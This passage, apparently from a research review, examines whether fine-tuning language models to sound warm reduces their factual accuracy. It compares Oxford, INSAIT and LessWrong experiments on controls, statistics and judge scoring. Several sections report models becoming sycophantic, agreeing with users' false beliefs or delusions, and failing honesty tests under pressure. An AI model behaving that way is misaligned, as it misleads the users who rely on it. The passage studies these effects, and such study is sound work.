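They subtract this from F and set negative results to zero. They correct B the same way, with "before" and "after" swapped.

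Suppose the model in the example scored 70% on four-option questions both before and after training. Its lucky guesses before training made up 30%/3 = 10% of all answers. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 30% gives 3%. Subtracting that from the uncorrected forgetting of 10% leaves a corrected forgetting of 7%, and the corrected gain is also 7%.

The correction assumes that guesses are uniform and that results before and after training are independent, and neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. If the fine-tuned model makes fresh guesses on the ten questions where the original had guessed, it will be wrong 75% of the time, giving 7.5 chance losses instead of 3. But it may repeat the original's guesses, which would reduce the number of chance losses. Running the original model twice and counting the answers that change would measure this noise directly.

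A model's average score can stay steady while its performance on individual questions or topics changes substantially. Harmon and colleagues' tests included s1.1, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen assistant trained further on a small set of worked reasoning problems. Its corrected accuracy on liberal arts subjects was 78.9% before and after that training, even though 5.4% of its answers went from right to wrong and 5.3% went from wrong to right. Its overall score rose from 71.3% to 73.5%, while its score on a small group of sports and film questions fell from 63.7% to 54.2%.

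Some of this is sampling noise, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.6. INTELLECT-2, a larger model barely changed from its original, still lost 1.3% of its answers and gained 1.4% across all the tests. The losses in s1.1 are well above 1.3%, though noise may differ between models of different sizes.

Ibrahim and colleagues report the capability tests only as averages, so readers can't tell whether Mistral-Small kept the same correct MMLU answers or lost some and gained as many others. They did compare answers in pairs on the factual tests, using McNemar's test, but this checks whether losses outnumber gains, so 10 losses and 10 gains would count as no effect. Publishing both counts for the original, warm and neutral models would be more informative, particularly if the warm model had lost different facts from the neutral one.

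### When "no difference" is a finding

A difference can fail to reach statistical significance because it is tiny or because the test has too few questions to detect it. To show that a loss is negligible, researchers must choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they are prepared to ignore, before they see the results. Two models count as equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the difference in their scores lies inside the margin. Researchers usually use a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

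A margin of 2 pp seems reasonable here, given that the average factual loss was about 7 pp. Mistral-Small's GSM8K score fell by 2.7 pp, from 84.9% to 82.2%. With 1,319 questions, and treating the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error is:

√[(0.849 × 0.151 + 0.822 × 0.178) / 1,319] = 1.44 pp

The 95% interval for the change, −5.5 to +0.1 pp, includes zero, so the fall isn't statistically significant. But the 90% interval, −5.1 to −0.3 pp, extends far beyond the 2 pp margin, so the result doesn't show that the models are equivalent either. Even if both models had scored 84.9%, the 90% interval would have extended 2.3 pp in each direction, so by this method 1,319 questions are too few to establish equivalence within 2 pp for this model.

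Because both models answered the same questions, the counts of changed answers would allow a more precise calculation:

standard error = √{[F + B − (B − F)²] / n}

If 8.0% of Mistral-Small's answers had changed from right to wrong and 5.3% from wrong to right, for instance, the standard error would be 1.0 pp and the 95% interval would run from −4.7 to −0.7 pp, so the same 2.7 pp fall would be statistically significant.

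MMLU is much larger, so it provides stronger evidence. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the changes for Mistral-Small and Llama-70b are within about 1 pp of zero and pass the equivalence test. Qwen-32b improved slightly. GPT-4o probably lost between 1.3 and 2.9 pp, which is small but not negligible by this standard.

On MMLU and GSM8K, the 95% intervals exclude a loss of 7 percentage points for every model except Llama-8b on MMLU. A large, general loss of ability therefore doesn't explain why warmth training lowered accuracy in most of the models, though narrower damage to their recall of facts remains possible.

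## Training on the same conversations without the tone

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported training three small models on unedited ShareGPT conversations, which contain ChatGPT's original responses. Neither the cold control nor the capability tests had included a model trained this way. On factual tests, the three models lost about as much accuracy as models trained on warm versions of the same text.

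### Three versions of the same conversations

The team rebuilt the Oxford dataset on a larger scale. They sorted about 93,500 ShareGPT conversations into the same six types, took 2,667 of each (all that the smallest type, advice, could provide) and removed 132 that had only one speaker. That left 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues used. Each conversation went into three training sets:

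- The no-tone set kept ChatGPT's responses unchanged.
- The warm set contained rewrites that followed the Oxford instructions for warmth.
- The adaptive set contained rewrites whose tone depended on the question: direct for facts, mathematics and code, firm where the user was mistaken, professional for refusals and high-stakes topics such as medicine or law, and warm for personal troubles.

The three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, are Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek made the third by training a Qwen3 model to reason at length before it answers. Because the second and third models share an origin, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be.

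Every run used LoRA with rank 16 and α = 32, a constant learning rate of 0.00002, 32 conversations per update, and one pass through the data. Only the training data differed between runs.

### Losses without any added warmth

The team tested the models on 11 benchmarks with 6,716 questions in total. Nine of them give a percentage score with room to move in both directions. These are the scores before and after training on the unedited responses:

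| Test | Llama | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39% → 25% | 83% → 84% | 82% → 55% |
| LogiQA (logic, multiple choice) | 34% → 34% | 54% → 48% | 47% → 39% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 43% → 44% | 76% → 63% | 63% → 61% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions, two options) | 74% → 65% | 82% → 73% | 73% → 70% |
| TriviaQA (trivia, free text) | 66% → 64% | 54% → 49% | 49% → 35% |
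| MedQA (medicine, multiple choice) | 59% → 57% | 66% → 63% | 68% → 58% |
| Medical-o1 (medicine, free text) | 43% → 42% | 49% → 37% | 47% → 37% |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | 50% → 34% | 31% → 63% | 68% → 42% |
| BeaverTails (safe responses) | 81% → 84% | 93% → 87% | 90% → 89% |

Scores fell in 22 of the 27 cases. Llama lost 14 percentage points on GSM8K, 9 on TruthfulQA and 16 on MASK. DeepSeek lost 27, 3 and 26 points on the same tests. The training text had no added warmth, so added warmth can't have caused these losses.

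Several of the drops are too large to be sampling error. TruthfulQA has 790 questions here, so the 95% interval for Llama's drop is roughly 4.5 to 13.5 percentage points. DeepSeek's 3-point drop on the same test could easily be due to chance.

The largest exception is Qwen3, whose score on MASK doubled. MASK pressures a model to assert something false, for instance by asking for an article that "proves" the moon landing was a hoax, and compares the result with what the model says without that pressure. Qwen3's score may have risen because it learned to refuse such requests instead of writing the false article, since a sixth of the training conversations are labeled as refusals. But Llama and DeepSeek trained on the same refusals and their scores fell, so refusals can't fully explain the rise.

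A lower GSM8K score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost arithmetic ability. The original Llama model scored 39% here and 77.1% on the same test in the Oxford study. Ibrahim and colleagues prompted the model to work through each problem first, whereas the example questions that Shi and colleagues print ask for a bare number in JSON, a structured data format. A model that skips its working will get more sums wrong, which may explain part of Llama's fall to 25%. DeepSeek's fall may have a similar cause, because its ability depends on long reasoning and ChatGPT's responses contain none.

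Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift between the multi-turn chats and the single-question tests. Their data are consistent with this, but the experiment doesn't test it, because all three training sets share the same chats. The no-tone model shows that the loss can occur without added warmth, but not which property of the conversations caused it.

The data cleaning is another possible cause. The team reports that 5,951 of the 16,002 conversations they sampled began with a response from ChatGPT instead of a message from the user. Many of these are presumably pieces of longer chats. The team deleted the opening response to suit the training software, so the user's next message may refer to deleted text.

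In more than a third of the examples, the model may have been trained to answer follow-up questions without the context they depended on. That resembles training on unknown facts, which increased errors in experiments by Gekhman and colleagues. Nobody has tested whether it affects accuracy here. The Oxford data came from the same collection and probably contained similar fragments, yet the cold models didn't become less accurate overall.

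### What is left after subtracting the no-tone model

A positive net warmth effect means that the warm model did worse than the no-tone one. This table gives the accuracy of the no-tone model, then that of the warm model, and the net warmth effect in percentage points:

| Test | Llama | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64%, 60%: **+4** | 49%, 45%: **+4** | 35%, 44%: **−9** |
| TruthfulQA | 65%, 65%: **0** | 73%, 76%: **−3** | 70%, 71%: **−1** |
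| MedQA | 57%, 56%: **+1** | 63%, 62%: **+1** | 58%, 59%: **−1** |
| MASK | 34%, 42%: **−8** | 63%, 65%: **−2** | 42%, 57%: **−15** |

On MASK, an "error" is a response that fails the honesty test. All three warm models made fewer of these errors than their no-tone counterparts, the opposite of what the trait-conflict hypothesis predicts. But with only 125 questions, the margin of error for each difference is about 12 percentage points, and only DeepSeek's difference is larger than that.

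TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA are the three factual tests that both teams used, though the formats differ. Averaged over these tests and the three models, error rates changed as follows:

- total change (warm minus original): +5.9 pp
- generic damage (no-tone minus original): +6.3 pp
- net warmth effect (warm minus no-tone): −0.4 pp

Ibrahim and colleagues found an average rise in errors of 7.3 percentage points on their versions of the same three tests, so the two teams measured a similar total loss after warmth training. They disagree about how much of that loss training without the tone can explain. In the INSAIT models, it accounts for all of the average loss.

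The average conceals some variety. Llama lost 6 pp on TriviaQA after warm training and only 2 pp after no-tone training, so in that case two thirds of the loss appears to come with the warmth. Whether the difference is real is another matter. TriviaQA has 500 questions in this suite, and if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the standard error is:

√[(0.64 × 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 500] = 3.1 pp

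The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 6 pp, either way, so the net warmth effect for Llama on TriviaQA could be anywhere from −2 to +10 pp. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives −15 to −3 pp, which excludes zero but is in the opposite direction from what the trait-conflict hypothesis predicts.

A paired comparison would probably narrow these intervals, but it requires the individual answers. The published scores are also rounded to whole percentages, and rounding alone can change a difference by up to 1 percentage point.

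None of these intervals accounts for differences between training runs, because the team report a single score for each model and test, with no repeated seeds. Scores also seem to vary between the team's experiments. The original Llama scores 59% on MedQA in this comparison but 55% in the experiment with prompts, under what appear to be the same instructions. That gap is as large as the net warmth effect on TriviaQA.

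The pooled average over the nine factual comparisons is −0.4 pp. If the choice of questions is the only source of chance, the margin of error is 1.9 pp, which would rule out a warmth effect anywhere near 7 pp. Treating the three models as three data points, to allow for differences between models and runs, widens the margin to 7 pp, and an effect of the size reported in the Oxford study is then only just outside it.

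Shi and colleagues' conclusion is closer to the pooled figures than to their title, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat*, which suggests that empathy isn't to blame. They conclude that distribution shift explains "much of the degradation", and when discussing the ShareGPT results, they attribute it to both the corpus and the choice of tone. "Much" is, if anything, an understatement for the factual tests, though it may overstate the role of distribution shift in individual cases such as Llama on TriviaQA.

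### Does the control differ only in tone?

The no-tone responses are ChatGPT's own, from 2023 or earlier. The warm ones are rewrites, made in the Oxford pipeline by GPT-4o, a newer and better model. Rewriting may have clarified muddled explanations or made the text more predictable and so less damaging to train on. If so, the warm set had an advantage unrelated to its tone.

Suppose training on the unedited text lowers accuracy by 6 pp, while training on the rewritten text lowers it by 3 pp for reasons unrelated to warmth and by another 3 pp because of warmth. Both models then lose 6 pp, so the comparison shows no warmth effect even though warmth lowered accuracy by 3 pp.

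The adaptive models were also trained on rewritten responses, but mostly not warm ones, so comparing them with the no-tone models partly tests whether rewriting itself reduced the damage. If it did, the adaptive models should have done clearly better. On the three factual tests, the adaptive models lost 5.8 pp on average, compared with 6.3 pp for the no-tone models and 5.9 pp for the warm models. These losses are nearly the same, so there is little sign that rewriting masked an effect of warmth on these tests.

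The results are different in mathematics. On GSM8K, the adaptive models beat the no-tone models by 5, 7 and 10 pp, and the warm Llama beat the no-tone Llama by 16 pp, with a margin of error of 3.5 pp. There is no obvious reason for a kinder tone to improve arithmetic. More likely, the rewritten responses lay out their steps more often or preserve the habit of following the answer format. The no-tone control therefore can't isolate tone on this test, and the GSM8K losses are weak evidence for or against an effect of warmth.

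On MASK, the adaptive models scored 70%, 68% and 72%, against 42%, 65% and 57% for the warm models, an average gap of 15 percentage points. This is the best evidence in the experiment that tone affects honesty, since both sets of responses were rewrites. But the adaptive models aren't neutral either, because their instructions asked for firmness towards mistaken users and professionalism in refusals. The gap could mean that firmness helps, that uniform warmth hurts, or both.

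There is also the question of whether unedited ChatGPT text is neutral in tone. The team measured empathy with CounselBench, a set of mental-health questions on which GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5:

| Model | Original | No-tone | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 |
| Qwen3 | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

No-tone training made all three models less empathetic, with Qwen3 dropping by almost a full point. The older ChatGPT responses seem to be cooler than what these newer assistants write by default. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* reports a similar result. Its models were trained on unedited ShareGPT responses, with the user messages rewritten to sound disagreeable. They scored no warmer than the original models and sometimes colder, although the scores came from the questionable warmth metric used in the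 Oxford study.

The no-tone control is in effect also a mild form of cold training, which strengthens the case that fine-tuning itself reduces accuracy. If accuracy fell steadily as models became warmer, the no-tone models should have become more accurate as they cooled, but they became less accurate. The warm and no-tone models also differed by about a point or more on the five-point warmth scale, but their factual accuracy did not differ consistently.

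Qwen3's warm version scored barely higher on empathy than the original (4.00 against 3.95), yet its accuracy fell by 9 pp on TriviaQA, 6 pp on TruthfulQA and 4 pp on MedQA. Such a small gain in warmth can't explain much of that loss. However, the empathy scores are rough, because the 367 test items contain only 100 different questions and the judge is a language model. The true change in empathy could be a modest increase or a modest decrease.

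### A sycophancy test with no room to fall

The INSAIT comparison provides evidence about accuracy but almost none about sycophancy. Its sycophancy test has 900 opinion questions from surveys on philosophy, politics and language technology research. In each, a user describes their views and the model then chooses from a list of answers. Choosing the answer that matches the user's views counts as sycophantic.

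Llama chose a different answer 3.7% of the time before fine-tuning, 4.2% after no-tone training and 3.6% after warm training. The corresponding rates were 6.4%, 4.1% and 4.4% for Qwen3, and 4.3%, 2.1% and 3.0% for DeepSeek. For each model, the gap between the no-tone and warm rates is 3 to 8 answers out of 900.

Llama already agreed with users 96% of the time on this test, so its score would have dropped by only 3.7 pp if warmth training had made it agree with every user. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models made 11 pp more errors than the originals when users stated a false belief, and this test could not have shown a change that large. It also uses questions of opinion, where agreeing with the user isn't necessarily a mistake.

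The team also did not give any of the ShareGPT-trained models questions with emotional messages attached. Only the original models and models trained on other data got those questions. The Oxford losses were largest when a user expressed sadness, so the no-tone control is missing from the condition where the trait-conflict hypothesis makes its strongest prediction.

### How both studies could be right

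In Oxford, control models trained on ShareGPT kept their accuracy. In Sofia, they lost it. The two experiments differed in nearly everything except the source of the conversations:

| | Oxford | INSAIT |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a control | Qwen-32b, Llama-70b, GPT-4o | Three models of about 8 billion parameters |
| Control responses | Rewritten to sound cold | Unedited |
| Training data | 1,617 conversations, two passes | 15,870 conversations, one pass |
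| Updates | About 200 | About 500 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Factual tests | Free text, graded by GPT-4o | Multiple choice, exact match or GPT-4o |

The update counts assume that each conversation made one training example (1,617 × 2 / 16 = 202, and 15,870 / 32 = 496). The training settings are for the open models. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how far training can move a model's weights. By this measure, the INSAIT training could move them about five times as far.

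Marek and colleagues' findings on model size and learning rates suggest that heavy training could well cause generic damage in eight-billion-parameter models that light training would not cause in a 32- or 70-billion-parameter model. Shi and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger models.

This explains why only one of the two sets of controls lost accuracy, but not why warmth added no further loss in the INSAIT models. If warmth reduced accuracy beyond the generic damage, the warm models should have lost more than the no-tone ones, however large the shared damage was.

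Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that both teams trained. In the Oxford study, its error rate on plain questions rose by only 0.2 percentage points after warmth training. In the INSAIT study, its net warmth effect averaged 1.7 percentage points over the three factual tests, which is well within the noise. In both studies, then, warmth itself made this model little or no less accurate on ordinary factual questions.

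The two studies differ on how much accuracy the same model lost in total. In the one with heavier training and different tests, the warm Llama lost 6 percentage points on TriviaQA, 9 on TruthfulQA and 3 on MedQA. The model's size can't explain the difference because it was the same in both studies, but the amount of training or the format of the tests could.

One simple explanation for the studies' different results is that fine-tuning of any kind causes most of the accuracy loss in small, heavily trained models, while warmth itself lowers accuracy in some larger ones. The Oxford results fit this only loosely. Accuracy on plain questions fell by 9.7 percentage points for Qwen-32b but by 4.8 for the larger Llama-70b, so the loss from warmth doesn't simply grow with size.

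Some of the INSAIT losses on MedQA and TruthfulQA could also be failures to answer in the required form, if no-tone training makes models worse at keeping to a multiple-choice format, as warmth training can. But a general difficulty with the format should have lowered the no-tone Llama's LogiQA score, which didn't change.

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests can also make the accuracy loss from warmth training look smaller. The INSAIT version of TruthfulQA has two options, so guessing would halve the measured loss, and the Oxford loss of 8.4 pp on free-text TruthfulQA would shrink to about 4.2 pp. Even that smaller loss is outside the range found for the three INSAIT models, whose net warmth effect on this test averaged −1.3 pp, with a margin of ±2.6 pp for the choice of questions.

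Two INSAIT tests asked for free text, as the Oxford tests did, and their results support different conclusions. On Medical-o1, where GPT-4o checked each final answer against a reference, the net warmth effects were 1, 2 and 0 pp. The no-tone models of Qwen3 and DeepSeek had already lost 12 and 10 pp on this test. Medical-o1 is the closest match to the Oxford version of MedQA, on which warm models made 8.6 pp more errors. Its results suggest that the multiple-choice format didn't hide the effect of warmth.

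On TriviaQA, the net effect of 4 pp in Llama and Qwen3 is close to the Oxford average of 4.9 pp, which is consistent with warmth impairing recall in those two models. DeepSeek's net effect is in the opposite direction, at −9 pp, but its no-tone version also deteriorated most, and the loss of its reasoning habit may have obscured any effect of tone. The 4 pp could also reflect scoring rather than recall, because the INSAIT version of TriviaQA accepts only answers that match the reference after minor normalisation. A warm model that wraps the right name in a friendly phrase could be marked wrong.

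The choice of control text may affect the results as much as the choice of models or tests. The Oxford team's cold rewrites probably removed many of ChatGPT's apologies to users. The no-tone responses keep those apologies, along with any rambling or clumsy wording in the originals. If those features reduce accuracy, no-tone models would become less accurate and cold models would not, even at the same size and with the same training. Neither team trained the same model on both kinds of control text, so the effect of the text can't be separated from the effects of size and training.

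## Style-matched baselines and errors in scoring

A style-matched baseline would avoid most of the problems with the cold and no-tone controls. It is a model trained on responses that match the warm ones in facts, length, format and rewriter, and differ only in warmth. Neither the Oxford nor the INSAIT team trained one.

Even with a perfect baseline, a warm model can look less accurate than it is if the friendly tone of its answers affects their scores.

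### What has to match

Each requirement addresses a different problem. If the warm rewrites drop or garble facts, the warm model learns mistakes unrelated to tone. Short training responses teach a model to write short answers, which leave less room for reasoning. Layout matters because numbered steps teach a model to show its working. The rewriter matters because rewriting can make text more predictable, which makes training on it less damaging.

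| | Cold control (Oxford) | No-tone control (INSAIT) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Probably close | As close as the warm rewrites are faithful |
| Length | Shorter by instruction | Not controlled |
| Format | Probably close | Not controlled |
| Rewriter | Same model, apparently one extra pass | None |

In their prompts, Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford also barred new bullet points from the warm responses but not from the cold ones. If they did make the cold set by removing the warmth from the warm set, any fact that GPT-4o lost in the warm rewrite would be missing from both, so the cold control would match the warm set more closely in facts than in length.

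The INSAIT comparison may be less tightly controlled. Shi and colleagues say they made their warm set with Oxford's "global warmth" prompt, but the version they print is the one Oxford wrote for live chat. That version restricts changes to style but doesn't limit length. If they used it as printed, their warm responses could be much longer than the originals.

Matching length is difficult because expressing warmth takes extra words. If a warm response opens with two sentences of sympathy, the neutral one needs two sentences of something else. Extra explanation might make the neutral text better training material, while filler might make it worse. Researchers can check for this by training one neutral model on padded text and another on unpadded text, then comparing their error rates.

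### Fresh answers, emojis and compliments

The LessWrong experiment with an increasingly erratic simulated user came closer to a style match. Its author took 2,500 opening questions from ShareGPT, discarded ChatGPT's old responses and had GPT-4o answer the questions afresh. The author also added 250 harmful requests with refusals as the answers, so that training would not weaken the model's refusals. The versions of this dataset included:

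- the fresh answers, unchanged
- warm and cold rewrites, in which GPT-4o was to change only the tone
- the fresh answers with emojis added
- the fresh answers with a compliment to the user in front, except where the subject was too serious

The control is the model trained on unchanged answers, and it has some advantages over the INSAIT control. Its training data are single questions with new answers, so they contain no apologies for earlier mistakes or references to deleted text. GPT-4o wrote both the control answers and the warm and cold rewrites, though the rewrites went through it one more time than the control answers did.

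The emoji and compliment versions are the closest matches because the rest of the text stays the same. They test whether superficial signs of friendliness are enough to change how a model behaves.

In the test conversations, Grok 3 played the user from a script, and GPT-4.1 judged how each trained model responded to the user's delusions. The warm model did noticeably worse than the control, and the cold model did noticeably better. The compliment model showed a small sign of harm. The emoji model also scored slightly worse, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

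In another version, the author trained a model on the emoji answers with instructions such as "be professional" in the prompt. The author expected a model that learns to use emojis despite such instructions to use them even more without them. This model also showed a small sign of harm.

These results suggest that warmth training makes a model more accommodating than the same training without the warmth does. They fit the trait-conflict hypothesis better than the INSAIT results do, but they concern delusions rather than factual accuracy.

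The evidence is also thin. There were only nine scripts, and although the author ran each one 15 times, repetition removes only some of the noise. Write σ_s for how much the difference between two models varies from script to script, and σ_r for how much it varies between runs of one script. The standard error of the average difference is then:

√[σ_s²/9 + σ_r²/(9 × 15)]

Repeating the conversations more times shrinks the second term but not the first. If the difference varied by 1 point between scripts, the standard error could never fall below a third of a point, however many repeats the author ran. The formula also leaves out differences between training runs.

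The author repeated the scoring with GPT-5 as the judge and got a similar result, though with only one run per script. A second benchmark of the same kind showed a similar trend. The author also read some of the transcripts and found that the warm model was more dangerous overall, but that the models were more alike than different and all tended to pull back when the user was most distressed.

The compliment version may understate the effect of praise. Because the rest of each answer stayed the same, the model learned to give a compliment and then answer as it otherwise would have. Instructing a model to add compliments had a stronger effect.

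### Adjusting for length afterwards

Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford controlled for answer length statistically. On the factual tests, the warm models' answers averaged 734 characters and the original models' 877. Longer answers were slightly more accurate, with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower per 100 extra characters. Adding length to the regression reduced the estimated effect of warmth training from 7.43 to 6.99 percentage points.

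The answers differ in length by 143 characters. At 0.32 pp per 100 characters, the expected drop is about 0.46 pp, close to the actual drop of 0.44 pp.

Total length may be the wrong thing to adjust for, because part of a warm answer is sympathy. If 200 of the 734 characters are pleasantries, the warm answers have 534 characters of substance against 877, a gap of 343. At the same rate, this gap would account for 1.1 pp of errors. Most of the effect would remain, unless characters of substance matter far more than the average character.

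A deeper problem with the adjustment is that the training itself changed the length of the answers. An 800-character answer is shorter than usual for the original model and longer than usual for the warm model. If models write more about subjects they know well, the original model's 800-character answer is probably about a subject it knows less well, and the warm model's about one it knows better. Comparing the two would then make warmth training look less harmful than it is. If models instead write more when they are unsure, the comparison would be biased in the opposite direction, and the regression doesn't show which is the case.

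Adjusting for length also removes part of what the study set out to measure. If warmth training makes a model less accurate by making it explain less, the lost accuracy is a real effect of the training, and users would experience it.

Matching the training data avoids both difficulties. The researcher fixes the length of each example response before training, so that length can't depend on how much the trained model knows. The warm model might still write shorter answers than the neutral one, but that would be an effect of the warmth.

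The Oxford adjustment compares the warm models with the originals. It doesn't address the difference in length between the warm and cold training sets.

### Five levels of warmth for one set of facts

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that shows how hard it is to vary warmth alone. They made it for *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. Steering changes a model's behaviour by shifting its internal activations while it runs, without further training. Each of the dataset's 1,000 prompts has a very cold, cold, neutral, warm and very warm response. The facts, the recommendation, the degree of certainty and the amount of agreement with the user were meant to stay the same across the five.

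Recent models wrote the responses, among them Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Astra then checked every response against a list of what it had to contain, without seeing the warmth labels. It found that:

- 94.7% of the responses kept all the required facts
- 90.2% met all six criteria on the list
- in 73.8% of the sets, all five responses met all six criteria

At least one response failed in about a quarter of the sets. Most factual failures were omissions. In 6,100 checks on individual facts, the response left the fact out or gave it incompletely 260 times and contradicted it 12 times.

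The failures also clustered within sets. If each response had failed independently, only about 60% of the sets (0.902⁵) would have been free of failures. Clustering helps a controlled comparison, because a missing fact can skew the comparison only when some of the five responses include it and others, such as the very warm one, don't.

In the first three rounds of 100 prompts, between 74% and 80% of the responses met all the criteria. Better procedures raised this to 96.2% for the final 700 prompts, which used a single model and small batches.

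Length was harder to control. Ogasawara and colleagues varied and constrained it because cold replies tend to be curt, but they call the result "only partially successful". The very warm response was longer than the very cold one in 79.5% of the sets, by an average of 7.7 words. A classifier given only the word count sorted responses into cold, neutral and warm with 48% accuracy, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common class.

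Adding simple features such as punctuation and counts of "we" and "you" raised this to 66%, not far below the 74% of a classifier that used the words themselves. But people express warmth in writing partly through exclamation marks and "we", so a baseline that matched the warm text in these features as well as in length would no longer be neutral.

In 503 of the sets, the correct response had to contradict something the user believed, and GPT-6 Astra flagged no response at any level as endorsing the false belief. This bears directly on the trait-conflict hypothesis because it shows that warm text can be produced in quantity without false agreement. The Oxford prompt, by contrast, asked for validation of the user's feelings, and the Oxford training data may include chats in which ChatGPT agrees with a user's false belief.

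Ogasawara and colleagues used only the two extreme levels for steering. The full set could also be used to fine-tune one model per level. If warmth reduces accuracy, errors should increase from neutral to warm to very warm. If any training on this text reduces accuracy, all five models should become less accurate by about the same amount. The neutral level would have to be the baseline, because the very cold responses express contempt, which could itself affect accuracy.

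### When tone affects the score

INSAIT's TriviaQA test accepts only exact matches, so, as Shi and colleagues note, a paraphrase can be marked wrong even when its meaning is close. Warm models probably paraphrase more, so exact matching would tend to exaggerate the harm from warmth. Accepting any answer that contains the reference answer would partly fix this, but could credit answers that mention several names.

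Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford used GPT-4o as a judge instead. They gave it the question, the model's answer, the correct answer and an incorrect one. They told it to mark the model's answer correct if any part agreed with the correct answer, and incorrect only if it agreed with the incorrect answer or contradicted the correct one.

This rule is lenient towards chatty answers because it does not penalise a friendly preamble. It also favours long answers, which have more chances to include something correct. This may be one reason longer answers had fewer errors.

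Some answers fit neither rule. When asked whether Denver's airport is the secret headquarters of an elite, the warm Llama-8b called the idea fascinating but speculative, noted that there was no official confirmation and encouraged the user to keep exploring. It neither endorsed nor denied the theory. The judge still has to give such an answer a mark, and the tone could determine which one.

Two of the study's authors marked 470 randomly sampled outputs to validate the judge, GPT-4o. Half were responses to the harmful requests in AdvBench, and the other 235 came from the four factual tests. On those 235, the two authors agreed with each other 95.7% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with one of them 90.2% of the time and with the other 86.0%.

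So the judge disagreed with a human on 10–14% of answers, more than the 7.4 pp effect the study reports. That is less alarming than it sounds. Let s be the chance that the judge marks a wrong answer as wrong, and f the chance that it marks a right answer as wrong. The measured error rate is then:

E(measured) = s·E + f·(1 − E)

If s and f are the same for both models, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by (s − f). With s at 90% and f at 10%, a true gap of 7 percentage points would be measured as 5.6. Scoring errors of this kind reduce the measured effect of warmth but can't create one.

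A judge that marks warm answers differently can create a false gap between the models. Suppose both models err on 20% of questions and the judge marks 90% of each model's wrong answers as wrong (s), but it also marks as wrong 5% of the original model's correct answers and 10% of the warm model's (f). The measured error rates are then 22% and 26%, a gap of 4 percentage points that comes entirely from the marking.

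The validation sample included both warm and original answers, so the team could compare the judge's reliability on each. But with only 235 answers, the comparison could miss a bias as large as the effect itself. If half the answers were warm and the judge disagreed with people on about 12% of each half, the margin of error for the difference between the two rates would be roughly 8 percentage points. The raters could also see how warm each answer was, and as authors they knew the hypothesis.

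There is some evidence against a large bias. The same judge found fewer errors on plain questions when the team instructed Llama-70b to be warm rather than training it, so the judge doesn't automatically count a warm answer as wrong. GPT-4o also judged INSAIT's Medical-o1 test, with a different prompt, and warm models did at most 2 percentage points worse than the no-tone models.

#### Refusals, cut-off answers and disputed keys

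The Oxford team excluded refusals from the results of every test except the disinformation one. It identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "as an AI" and "I cannot", which can also occur in answers that go on to give a diagnosis. On MedQA, the filter removed 633 of the original Llama-70b's 14,000 answers across all conditions but only 50 of the warm version's. For Llama-8b, it removed 708 of the original's answers and 56 of the warm version's.

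If the original models refused mostly hard questions, leaving those questions out made them look more accurate by comparison, because the warm models attempted the same questions and would have got more of them wrong. Even if the warm models got all the extra questions wrong, this would add less than 5 percentage points to their MedQA error rates. This effect can't explain the two largest accuracy losses, since the filter removed fewer than 100 MedQA answers from each version of Qwen-32b and Mistral-Small.

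The 300-token limit could also lower a model's score if the model opens with sympathy and is cut off before it answers. At about four characters per token, the limit allows around 1,200 characters, well above the average response length for both kinds of model. The average doesn't show how many responses reached the limit, so these would have to be counted for each model.

TruthfulQA has a different problem in that some of its answer keys are open to dispute. The LessWrong experimenter, who had trouble reproducing the Oxford results, cites a question about what happens if you open an umbrella indoors. The listed wrong answer is bad luck, and the right one is that you might knock something over. A model that said people tend to call it bad luck could be marked wrong, although that statement is true. The original and warm models are scored with the same keys, but a chatty model may bring up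 folk beliefs more often and so lose more marks.

The multiple-choice form also has a weakness, because an answer's wording can hint at whether it is correct. Ogasawara and colleagues cite work by Namjoo and colleagues, who built a simple classifier that looks only at the answers' length, negation and hedging. Without reading the question, it ranked a correct TruthfulQA answer above an incorrect one 71.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. This fell to 52.8% after the researchers removed the pairs whose wording most revealed the correct answer. In INSAIT's version, the model chooses between two answers. If fine-tuning made it more or less likely to choose cautious wording, its score could change without any change in its factual knowledge.

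#### Scoring the same answers twice

A direct test of the marking needs no new training. Researchers could take the original model's answers, have a rewriter make them warm without changing their content, and score them again with the same judge. A neutral rewrite of the same answers would show how much the rewriting itself matters:

scoring error from tone = E(original answers, warm rewrite) − E(original answers, neutral rewrite)

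If adding warmth to answers lowered their scores by 1 percentage point, scoring errors could explain only a small part of the Oxford effect. A drop of 5 points might mean that they explain most of it. Removing the warmth from the warm models' answers should raise their scores by about the same amount.

People would have to check a sample of the rewrites. In the five-level dataset, 5.3% of responses did not keep all the required facts, and a similar failure rate here could produce a difference nearly as large as the one being studied.

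### Measuring the warmth

To match two models on warmth, researchers have to measure it. The Oxford team used the SocioT score, which agreed with people's judgements of empathy only 31% of the time in tests by Shi and colleagues.

That figure is the average of two different results. SocioT agreed with people 11.7% of the time when an empathetic response was compared with a short, neutral one, and 50.7% of the time when the two responses had similar lengths and practical content.

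These pairs were hard for every method, partly because Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements, so the second result is less serious than it looks. The best automatic evaluator scored 60.7%, and GPT-4o scored 57.2%. On factual questions of similar length, SocioT scored 66%, within the range of the other methods.

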